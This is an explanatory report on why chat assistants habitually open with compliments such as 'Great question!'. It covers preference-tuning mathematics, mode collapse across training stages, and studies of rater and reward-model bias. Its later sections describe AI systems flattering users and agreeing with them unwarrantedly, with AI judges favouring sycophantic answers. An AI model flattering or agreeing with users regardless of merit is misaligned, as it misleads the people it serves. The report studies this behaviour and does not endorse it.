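An answer of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5 has a total log-probability of −150. If a three-token opener such as "Great question!" adds −2 and the rest of the answer keeps its probabilities, the total falls to −152. The answer is then less typical by the equation, which uses the total, but more typical by the fitted measure, which uses the average, because the average rises to −152/103, or about −1.476.

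Making an answer longer can never raise its total log-probability, because each extra token multiplies the probability by at most one. The average log-probability per token rises whenever the opener is more predictable per token than the text that follows. In this example, "Great question!" raises the average if the base model gives it more than about a 1% chance of starting the answer, which corresponds to a combined log-probability of −4.5.

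However, the average rises by only 0.024, which increases the reward by 0.014 when α is 0.57. If the two versions are otherwise equally good, the fitted model predicts that raters will choose the one with the compliment about 50.3% of the time, or about 51.5% for a 20-token answer with the same average. It would take tens of thousands of comparisons to distinguish a 50.3% preference from chance.

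When two openers are the same length, total and average log-probability rank the answers' typicality the same way. Suppose the alternative to "Great question!" is "Shrewd question!", which is also three tokens long and has a total log-probability of −9. The answer with "Great question!" is more typical, and the fitted model predicts that raters will choose it about 51% of the time. The regression is therefore clearer evidence that raters prefer the more familiar of two compliments than that they prefer a compliment to none. The equation would need a separate term to capture a preference for praise itself.

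These predictions weight every token equally, but raters may not. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform where people compare chatbot answers, lists *prefix bias* among the known problems of preference data, meaning that the early part of an answer disproportionately influences the rater's choice. It also warns that some users may not read both answers carefully before they vote. An opener could then matter much more than its share of the tokens, which is three in 103. It could also count against the answer if the rater finds the compliment grating. An average over the whole answer would miss either effect.

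## How preference tuning can turn a leaning into a fixed phrase

Based on the HelpSteer estimate, a rater choosing between two answers that differ only in their compliment picks "Great question!" over "Shrewd question!" about 51% of the time. Yet users describe assistants that open with the same words again and again. Preference tuning could explain how such a slight preference leads to this repetition. It balances gains in reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and when that penalty is weak, a small gain in reward can greatly change the probability of each phrase.

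### What preference tuning aims at

For a given prompt, the usual objective is to find the model π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y) / π_ref(y) over the answers y that π gives. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and positive otherwise. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

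As sums over all possible answers, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

A reward r(y) equals β times the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), so the two sums fit into one:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β))]

The products π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, π*. The objective then becomes

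J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best possible model is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Preference tuning multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also reaches this formula, and adds that any answer the reference model could give still has some probability at the optimum. A stock phrase can therefore take most of the probability from other phrasings without reducing theirs to zero.

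Z cancels when the formula compares two answers, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · e^((r_a − r_b)/β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay as they were in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering β doesn't change this. But if the rewards differ even slightly, the odds can depend heavily on β. A difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 1.1 when β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.001.

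### Familiarity as a tie-breaker

Equally useful openers would thus keep their original odds if raters cared only about usefulness. Zhang and colleagues get a different result because their reward includes a term for familiarity, α · log π_ref(y). Inside the exponential, that term becomes a power of the reference probability:

e^((α/β) · log π_ref(y)) = π_ref(y)^(α/β)

The formula for the optimum already contains π_ref(y) once, so the powers add up to

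π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The noise term in their equation cancels here too. In the *sharpening exponent* γ, the 1 comes from the penalty for drifting and α/β comes from the raters. Without typicality bias, γ is 1, and the tuned model matches the reference model among equally useful answers. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones.

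This effect is similar to lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choices are. A temperature of T raises the probabilities to the power 1/T, so a γ of 3 resembles a temperature of one third. The match is only approximate, because temperature acts on one token at a time and γ acts on whole answers. Users also can't adjust γ, because training has changed the model's own probabilities.

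Familiarity hardly matters when only one answer is correct, because r_true then decides the outcome. But when Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, a request with fifty equally correct answers, it replied "California" 95 times out of 100. Strong sharpening would produce this kind of result, though we can't determine the cause from the count alone.

### Four openers

Suppose an assistant has four equally useful ways to begin its answer about file formats: a compliment, the name of the format, a restatement of the question, or "Sure!". The reference model uses the most common of them 40% of the time and the others 30%, 20% and 10%. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, γ is 3.

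Cubing the four probabilities gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1, so the shares after preference tuning are 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The compliment's share rises from 40% to 64% if it was the most common opener before tuning, but falls from 20% to 8% if it was third, in which case a different opener becomes the habit.

Now suppose that raters also like the praise itself, and that a compliment adds 0.25 to the reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater choosing between two otherwise equal answers would pick the one with the compliment 56% of the time. At a β of 0.1, this bonus multiplies the odds of a compliment by e^2.5, or about 12.2.

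| Compliment's share in the reference model | Familiarity only | Praise bonus only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 89% | 96% |
| 20% | 8% | 75% | 51% |

In the first row, the two effects work together. In the second, they conflict, and the raters' typicality bias lowers the compliment's frequency from 75% to 51%. A compliment that starts at 20% needs a bonus of (α + β) · log 2, or about 0.21, to become as common as an opener that starts at 40%.

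Typicality bias amplifies whichever opener is already most likely, whether or not it is praise. The stylistic explanation therefore needs a separate reason why a compliment was more likely than "Sure!" before raters' preference for typical text took effect. Sharpening raises every probability to the same power, which never changes their order. If the compliment became the most likely opener only during tuning, the cause must be something else, possibly a reward for praise.

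γ applies to the whole answer, but the example also treats each opener as if it were a complete answer. An opener with a 40% share and ten equally likely continuations produces ten answers at 4% each. One with a 30% share and two equally likely continuations produces two answers at 15% each. With γ at 3, the second opener ends up about ten times as common as the first. The shares in the table hold only if the answers vary to the same degree after each opener.

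### How large the exponent could be

Putting the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 for α straight into the formula with a β of 0.1 gives a γ of 6.7, which would take the leading opener from 40% to 87%. But the estimate applies to the average log-probability per token, not to the total. If all the candidate answers are L tokens long, the average is the total divided by L, and the exponent becomes

γ = 1 + α / (β · L)

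For answers of 100 tokens, γ is then only about 1.06, and the leading opener rises from 40% to 41%. Reaching a γ of 3 would take a β of about 0.003, which is possible, since GX-Chen and colleagues use 0.001 as their example of a weak penalty. Developers may also rescale rewards before training, which has the same effect as changing β. And if raters pay more attention to the first sentence, the exponent for openers would be higher than an average over the whole answer suggests. The derivation shows that sharpening can turn a slight leaning into a habit, but neither it nor the HelpSteer estimate shows that sharpening is strong enough to do so in any commercial assistant.

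Another complication is that Zhang and colleagues use π_ref both for the reference model and for the base model that measures familiarity. The reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned one, as it is for Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, so two distributions multiply:

π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β)

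where π_SFT is the supervised fine-tuned model. The leading opener in the fine-tuned model then need not win. Suppose it gives the four openers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, with the compliment first, while the base model gives the same openers 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%. With α/β at 2, the compliment falls from 40% to about 5%, and the second opener rises to 65%. A researcher who wanted to predict the habit would need the probabilities from both models.

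The formula describes the optimum, and real training may stop early or miss it. The formula therefore shows which way preference tuning pushes an assistant, but not exactly where the assistant ends up.

### Other causes of narrowing

Typicality bias is one of several proposed causes of mode collapse, and Zhang and colleagues present it as making the others worse.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to the penalty. With β at 1 and two possible answers, the tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If raters favour one opener 60 to 40 and the reference model already favours it 80 to 20, the tuned model will use it 86% of the time. This happens even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly and the raters have no bias towards familiar wording. Dropping the penalty would be worse, because the model would then always use an opener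 that only 51% of raters preferred.

They propose a different penalty, which pushes the model to spread its probability to match the raters' split. In tests with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a version of this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. But the simplest version ruined OPT-1.3B's text, with a perplexity of over 2,300 against about 7 for ordinary tuning. The pull towards the reference model keeps the output readable, even though it passes on that model's stock phrases.

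*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that a rare success counts for more than a common one. Some developers now leave the penalty out of part of their training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the last stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, has no penalty. The formula for γ does not apply to such a stage, because it divides by β, which is zero without the penalty.

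Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow output, because it makes the example answers more probable without rewarding equally good answers that aren't among the examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in one open model's fiction, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used to train it after the base stage. Nobody seems to have traced "Great question" in this way.

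The *chat template*, the fixed layout of markers around each message that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, may also contribute. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same tasks both with the full template and as plain instructions. Across nine tasks, output was more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When they asked for 1,024 random news items, plain instructions produced a mixture of topics, while the template produced mostly science.

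Their token-by-token measurements matter more for openers, because early in the answer, where a compliment would appear, the model's choices were more predictable with the template than without it. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones restored only a little variety, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it. Yun and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate the layout with the answers used in tuning. If so, the template triggers a habit learned in training at the start of every reply. One weakness of the comparison is that, without a template, a model may continue the text instead of answering it, so some of the extra variety may come from output that no user would want.

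One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning. Its output was still less varied with the template on eight of nine tasks, so the effect does not require raters. With the template, its output was also the most varied of the five on every task. This is consistent with preference tuning narrowing output further, but the five models differ in many other ways.

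### The stage at which variety disappears

If typicality bias were the main cause, most of the loss of variety should occur when training first uses preference data. Researchers can check this in models whose developers release a copy after each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues did so for three versions of Olmo 3 that share a base model. *Think* reasons at length before it answers, *Instruct* answers directly, and *RL-Zero* skips both supervised fine-tuning and preference data. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

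| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the larger loss of diversity in both fully trained versions, Think and Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between the two to their training examples. Think learned from the answers of only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A model that learns from other assistants' answers could also pick up their stock phrases.

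Instruct is closer to an everyday chat assistant, and it lost a substantial amount at the preference stage. Typicality bias may have contributed, but some of the preference data came from a GPT model's judgments instead of people's. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning also started from the Think model, so Instruct's figure of −38 includes a partial recovery from Think's larger loss.

These figures are a poor guide to openers because they compare the meaning of several answers to the same prompt, while "Great question" recurs across prompts. Variety in meaning and variety in wording can also change in opposite directions. On story writing, Think's answers became much more alike in meaning than the base model's, yet their vocabulary became more varied. A stock opener has the reverse pattern, with the same words starting very different answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion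 in LLMs* cites an experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback reduced variety across prompts for summaries but made no meaningful difference for following instructions.

Other models lose variety at other points in training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, lost variety at every stage after the base model. They asked models to choose at random according to stated odds, then measured how far the choices were from those odds on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The average distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after direct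 preference optimisation and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

Jang and colleagues also compared three base models with their assistant versions. For Llama 3.1, whose training included human feedback, the distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34. For Mistral 7B, which its developer describes as fine-tuned without human feedback, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45. A model's choices can therefore narrow a great deal without preference ratings. Extra training on ordinary text did not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, many of them code, did about as well as its base model, while the assistant version did far worse.

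In a related test, they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Removing "Great question" might likewise just make another phrase more common. If a developer banned the opener with a 64% share and the other three kept their proportions, the runner-up's share would rise from 27% to 75%.

Training can also restore variety. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning on Instruct's broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) studied a small Qwen2.5 assistant that gave heads a 68% probability when the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. They trained it with a reward that favoured outcomes it produced too rarely and penalised those it produced too often, and the probability fell to 4%. Changes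 to prompts and sampling settings helped much less, with the best one removing 19% of the error across their tests.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes the most general case that supervised fine-tuning need not narrow a model. It compares how often two of a model's answers to the same question match with how often two people's answers do, so 1 is the human level and 2 means the model's answers match twice as often. On social surveys, three of the four models started between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 after fine-tuning on enough human responses. On programming problems, where the measure used similarity between programs instead of exact matches, some models started above the human level and others below it, and they moved towards it from both directions. The paper also proves that the gap in variety shrinks to zero as a model's probabilities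 approach those of the data.

By the same argument, if one in ten training examples begins with "Great question", a model fitted closely to those examples will begin roughly one in ten answers the same way, until a later stage of training changes that rate.

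## Why the habitual phrase is a compliment

Typicality bias strengthens whichever opener is already most common, so the stylistic explanation also needs a reason why that opener is a compliment. Base models could have learned the compliment from records of human speech, or assistants could have learned it from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, which may come from older assistants.

### "Good question" in human speech

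People opened answers this way long before chatbots did. In *That's a Great Question*, a segment of the language radio programme A Way with Words, a retired federal employee recalls a speaker in the late 1990s who called one question after another great. The hosts reply that the phrase was well established by 1975 and that the press printed similar examples in the 1940s. They guess that it spread with print and broadcast interviews.

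Language Lore's *That's a Really Great/Good/Interesting Question* (2013) notes that the phrase compliments the questioner, warns that the speaker may not have an adequate answer, and keeps the conversation going. A journalist in ruk.ca's *That's a good question, Bruce* says it gives an interviewee about seven seconds to think, but has also heard it from people who are tired of the question. The radio hosts hear it from guests who are stuck and from guests who are especially well prepared. So a listener can't infer much about the question from the compliment.

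A chatbot doesn't need to stall for seven seconds. But a transcript usually records the phrase without the pause, so a base model trained on transcripts learns only that answers sometimes begin with "Great question."

Some people also repeat the phrase as mechanically as any assistant. McDonnell, in *A great question*, describes a medical student who began five answers in a row with "That is a great question!" after an online lecture. Human openings are generally repetitive. *Pragmatic competence in multi-party talk* reports a study by Evison (2013) in which the twenty forms most likely to begin a speaker's turn began 64% of utterances in a collection of academic speech and 59% in social conversation. Those figures cover all turns, so they don't give the rate of compliments. They do mean that the speech in a base model's training text already relies on a small set of openings before anyone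 rates an answer.

Written answers probably open with praise less often than spoken ones, because someone replying on a forum can think for ten minutes without an awkward silence, and an editor may cut a compliment that adds nothing. This is conjecture without counts of both. If it is right, "Great question" is a familiar way to begin an answer in human text, but not necessarily the most common.

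### The compliment's rank in a base model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared three assistants with their base models. Each assistant wrote answers by always choosing its most likely token. At every position, the base model then ranked the possible next tokens given the same preceding text. For Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, the base model ranked the assistant's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

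The remaining tokens, which Lin and colleagues call *shifted*, were often stylistic. Examples include "Hello", "Thank", "glad" and the "Great" that begins "Great question". The assistant and the base model differed most near the beginning of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the assistant's chosen token ranked, on average, higher than fifth among the base model's predictions.

A simple version of the stylistic explanation does not easily account for the compliment. If "Great" is a shifted token, the base model ranked at least three other tokens above it at that point. Raters who merely preferred text that is more probable under the base model would have favoured those other tokens. Something else in the tuning, such as the example answers or a reward for praise, must have made the compliment more likely.

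But Lin and colleagues don't report how often "Great" appeared or which assistants produced it. A base model given a bare question may repeat the question or add more, so some of the tokens ranked above "Great" may not begin an answer. "Great" could rank higher among the tokens that do.

Two of their three assistants, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, were trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning from human feedback. All three showed similar shifts in common tokens such as "However" and "Here", so example answers alone can change an assistant's style. *The Imitation Game* (2026) later applied the same method to models trained on reasoning and mathematics. It found that much of the shift from supervised fine-tuning concerned what to say and how to present it, while reinforcement learning changed the base model's probabilities much less. Compliments are rarely called for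 in such tasks, but the result is another reason to look for the origin of stock openers in the example answers.

### Example answers that teach an opening

A few examples can set an assistant's tone. Lin and colleagues showed this without training a model, by placing a system prompt and three example answers before the user's question. They wrote the examples to begin by affirming the user's query, then give details, and end with an engaging summary. GPT-4 scored the resulting answers for engagement from 1 to 5.

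| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Engagement |
|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 3.09 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.23 |
| Base model, restyled examples and system prompt | 4.65 |
| Chat model | 4.70 |

With the restyled examples, the base model did almost as well as the chat model, although the system prompt, which also described a polite assistant, may account for some of the gain. An engaging answer doesn't have to contain praise, since affirming a query can mean restating it warmly, and Lin and colleagues describe their openings as rephrasing the question. Still, this is a documented case of people deliberately writing friendly openings into the examples a model imitates.

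Companies that pay people to write example answers may give them similar instructions. If those instructions ask for a friendly or encouraging tone, writers could open with "Great question" even if nobody asked them for compliments. This is a conjecture, because most companies keep their instructions private.

Open datasets offer a better test. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes conversations in which volunteers wrote both the users' messages and the assistant's replies. Users reported anecdotally that models trained on these conversations sounded less robotic than commercial ones. The volunteers had a median age of 26 and were 89% male, so their manners may differ from those of paid writers.

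A researcher could classify the first sentence of every reply in that collection, in UltraChat, whose conversations a chatbot generated, and in the training data of Tülu 3, an openly released family of assistants. If the volunteers seldom opened with praise but the chatbot-generated replies often did, that would suggest assistants pick up the habit from training on other assistants' replies. Ideally the comparison would match the kinds of question, since people may praise a question about ethics more readily than a request to fix a spreadsheet. Without such counts, the idea that example answers made the compliment a leading opener remains a plausible guess.

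### Copying from other assistants

Developers often train new assistants on example answers from existing ones, as Olmo 3's developers did. Lin and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning data comes mainly from human writers or proprietary models such as GPT-4. A new assistant can therefore learn an older one's compliment unless the developer filters it out.

People can also carry style from one assistant to another. Lin and colleagues restyled their examples because they found answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 better structured, more engaging and more polite than plain ones. They imitated that style but wrote the text themselves, so a search for copied sentences would not detect the influence.

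But a model trained on an assistant's answers doesn't always pick up its chattiness. Lin and colleagues say that Alpaca, a dataset they describe as collected from ChatGPT, often has a plain and basic style. Their example is an answer about renewable energy that begins "Solar energy, wind energy". The style a new model learns depends on which answers the developer collected and the prompts used to elicit them.

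Shared phrases are weak evidence of copying. Forum users report the same compliments from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all three have told the same coffee joke. Their developers could have copied from one another, but they could also have trained on the same websites or hired raters with similar tastes. In a Chinese forum thread about DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, users blamed the model's odd wording on *distillation*, or training one model on another's output. Wu and colleagues call that explanation speculative.

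Base models may also pick up the habit before any fine-tuning. People have been posting chatbot answers online since late 2022, so newer base models have probably been trained on many of them. A recent base model would then be more likely to produce the compliment than one from 2021, even if people used the phrase no more often than before. Researchers can test this conjecture by comparing openly released base models with different training cut-off dates.

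A compliment could have spread from one assistant to the next through copying, but the developer of the first assistant to use it must have introduced the habit some other way, through human examples, ratings or a deliberate choice.

### Why the first words matter

Each token of an answer depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier words. "Great question!" makes a conversational explanation more likely to follow than a bare list of file formats. Lin and colleagues found that a base model could answer a question fluently once they supplied the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Unlike the question alone, those words indicate that an answer comes next.

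Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many ways a model can plausibly continue. Their *branching factor* is

B = e^H

where H is the average *entropy* per token, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write next. If two tokens are equally likely, B is 2. If one has a 95% chance and the other 5%, B is about 1.2. Across the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested, tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer the drop could be much larger, for example from 12 to 1.2.

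So tuned models have very few likely openings for a given prompt. The measure doesn't show which openings these are, and they may differ from prompt to prompt. Yang and colleagues limited each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so the measure could miss an opener that a model would use in 5% of its answers.

When base models were given short openings in the style of a tuned assistant, their branching factor also fell quickly. This suggests that tuning steers a model towards stylistic tokens such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text the base model could already produce. A small change at the first word could then make the whole answer sound like an assistant's. This would explain why an assistant settles on a stock opening, but not why the opening is a compliment, since "Sure" contains no praise.

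*Nudging* (2024) helps explain why the beginning of a response is so easy to change. It compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo, and found that the two versions disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain. Its method inserts a few of the tuned model's tokens at those points and lets the base model write the rest. The first word is plausibly such a point, since a base model can respond to a question in many ways.

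The link between an opener and what follows also affects preference tuning. Raters usually judge a whole answer, so a reward can strengthen a compliment they never cared about. Suppose that answers beginning "Great question!" tend to continue with a fuller explanation, and raters like the explanation. Training then makes the entire answer more likely, including the compliment, even if nobody likes the compliment for its familiarity or its flattery. No experiment described here has tested this conjecture on praise openers. If it is correct, adding the compliment to an otherwise identical answer should increase the reward little or not at all.

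### Measuring the compliment at each training stage

The most direct check is to calculate the probability of a praise opener on the same questions in an open base model, its supervised fine-tuned version, and its preference-tuned version. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 would both be suitable because their developers released models from successive training stages.

The probability of a particular opener is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model begins with "Great" 10% of the time, follows it with "question" 60% of the time, and then adds an exclamation mark 80% of the time, the probability of "Great question!" is

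0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.048, or 4.8%

The researcher would repeat this for other compliments and add up the results, counting overlapping phrases only once. Because no list covers every wording, the researcher could also sample several hundred answers from each version and classify their first sentences. Vennemeyer and colleagues' annotation rules would limit the count to praise, because they exclude encouragement that contains no evaluation, and "Thank you for asking!" wouldn't count either.

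A base model may not answer a question given on its own, and the chat template can itself narrow the range of a tuned model's openings. All three versions should therefore get the question in the same plain question-and-answer layout, and the tuned versions should also be tested separately in their usual template. The base model could also be given each question twice, once in a radio interview and once in a written list of frequently asked questions. If the compliment is much more likely in the interview, that would support the idea that base models learned it from speech.

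The invented results below show how the check could find where the habit comes from. In the first two rows, the compliment is already the most common opener after supervised fine-tuning.

| Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 60% | Text the base model learned from |
| 2% | 35% | 60% | Example answers |
| 2% | 3% | 60% | Preference tuning |

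The stylistic explanation would not easily account for the third row, because typicality bias has little to amplify when a compliment is rare in both earlier versions. The first two rows would not show what caused the last increase, since either familiarity or a liking for praise could raise a leading compliment from about a third of answers to 60%.

The formula for preference tuning offers a way to separate those two causes. For two openers, a and b, it predicts

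log [π*(a) / π*(b)] = log [π_SFT(a) / π_SFT(b)] + (α/β) · log [π_base(a) / π_base(b)] + (r_true(a) − r_true(b)) / β

The first term on the right comes from the fine-tuned model, the second from typicality bias, and the third from any other difference in reward. A researcher could estimate α/β from pairs of openers that contain no praise and are about equally useful, then use that ratio to predict how common the compliment should be.

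Suppose that estimate is 0.5, and that the compliment is half as common as naming the file format in the fine-tuned model and one eighth as common in the base model. With the estimate as the exponent, the predicted odds after preference tuning are 0.5 × (1/8)^0.5, or about 0.18. If the tuned model instead uses the compliment twice as often as it names the format, the odds are about 11 times the prediction. Familiarity alone then can't explain the habit. A reward for praise is a good candidate for the rest, although a reward for the text that usually follows the compliment would have the same effect.

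The prediction would be rough even so, because the formula describes whole answers under ideal training.

Lin and colleagues made a related comparison, but only between base models and finished assistants, and they did not report how often replies opened with praise. It is unclear whether anyone has published the full three-stage check for compliments.

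## Do raters and reward models reward praise itself?

A preference for praise could make compliments common even if they were rare at first, which typicality bias could not do. The approval explanation therefore requires evidence that praise itself makes human raters more likely to choose a response, or that it raises the response's score from a reward model.

### Answers rewritten to be more agreeable

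In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test that comes close to testing "Great question" itself. They studied five features of chatbot prose: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 queries and then rewrote every answer to contain more of the feature. Because rewriting can change other things too, GPT-4o then rewrote the result again to remove the feature. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer.

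Their example of a sycophantic rewrite answers a question about the health benefits of exercise. The plain version starts with the benefits, while the rewrite starts with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and later mentions "your insightful question".

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The raters were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, recruited through the research platform Prolific. They could vote for a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork Preference data, scored the same pairs. Three assistants, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, served as *AI judges*. Each received the query with both answers and had to pick the better one.

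People preferred the sycophantic version in about 50% of pairs, the reward models slightly less often, and the AI judges in roughly 75% to 85%.

People did not favour flattery on average in this test. But with 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so the test could have missed a preference large enough to matter. In the earlier example with four openers, raters chose the compliment 56% of the time, and that was enough to raise its share of answers from 20% to 75%. A researcher would need about 540 pairs for an 80% chance of telling 56% from 50%.

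The raters had almost no shared view of where the flattery helped. The published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only 19 of the 85 pairs with a clear majority, or 22%. Random votes would be unanimous in 25% of such pairs if nobody voted for a tie, and in fewer if some did. Either the differences were too slight to matter or tastes varied from person to person. Such low agreement makes it unlikely that the 50% average came from flattery clearly improving half of the answers and clearly spoiling the rest.

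The reward models matched people's average but disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of pairs. Because people split evenly overall, choosing at random would have produced 50% disagreement. The models could hardly have done better if the human majorities were themselves close to random.

### Praise mixed with agreement

The 100 queries for the sycophancy test all expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each answer more agreeable, for instance by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without going over the top. The instruction did not mention compliments. A rewrite might only concede that modern art is lazy, or only praise the question.

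If raters liked the compliments but disliked the slanted verdicts, or the reverse, the two reactions could cancel out and give 50%. The raters were also reading other people's queries, so none of the praise was for them. Every query was a single message in English, whereas users complain most about compliments that recur throughout a conversation.

### AI judges as a source of praise

The difference between people and AI judges matters because developers also train chatbots on AI feedback, as with UltraFeedback and Olmo 3's Instruct version. If AI judges favour flattery when people are indifferent to it, this training could teach chatbots to flatter users.

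With β at 1, preference tuning multiplies the reference model's odds of giving a flattering answer by the raters' odds of preferring it. Suppose the reference model gives a flattering answer 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. Human raters who split evenly would leave that share unchanged. A judge that prefers the flattering answer 80% of the time would quadruple the odds to 1 to 1, raising the share to 50%. A smaller β would raise it further. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how often a model would open with praise, because the actual judges were responding to agreement as well as praise. The three judges also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may judge differently.

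The instructions a developer gives the judge can matter too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for desirable values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric credited answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

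They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that applied these rubrics. Twenty copies learned from rubrics that emphasised a value, and twenty from rubrics that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. A copy trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.9%. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. For supportiveness, the gap reached 6.0 points.

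These effects are small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the twenty values because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy. Twenty values picked at random moved the results in both directions. The test cases measure unwarranted agreement, so they do not show whether the trained models gave more compliments. But a developer who asks an AI judge to favour supportive answers could plausibly get "Great question" in the same way. The approval explanation would then be right that a reward for praise caused the habit, although no person had approved of the praise.

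### Teaching a reward model to ignore a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer showed a given feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer. They then trained the reward model on the altered pairs, with the original winner still marked as better. Since the feature appeared only in the losing answers, the model learned to stop rewarding it.

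*Miscalibration*, the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority chose differently, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average across the five features. The average gap between how often models and people chose the rewritten version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Model's preference for the feature | Miscalibration |
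|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, although the confidence interval runs from an 11-point fall to a 19-point rise, so the true effect could be in either direction. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection. The reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the new pairs pushed them further from the human rate.

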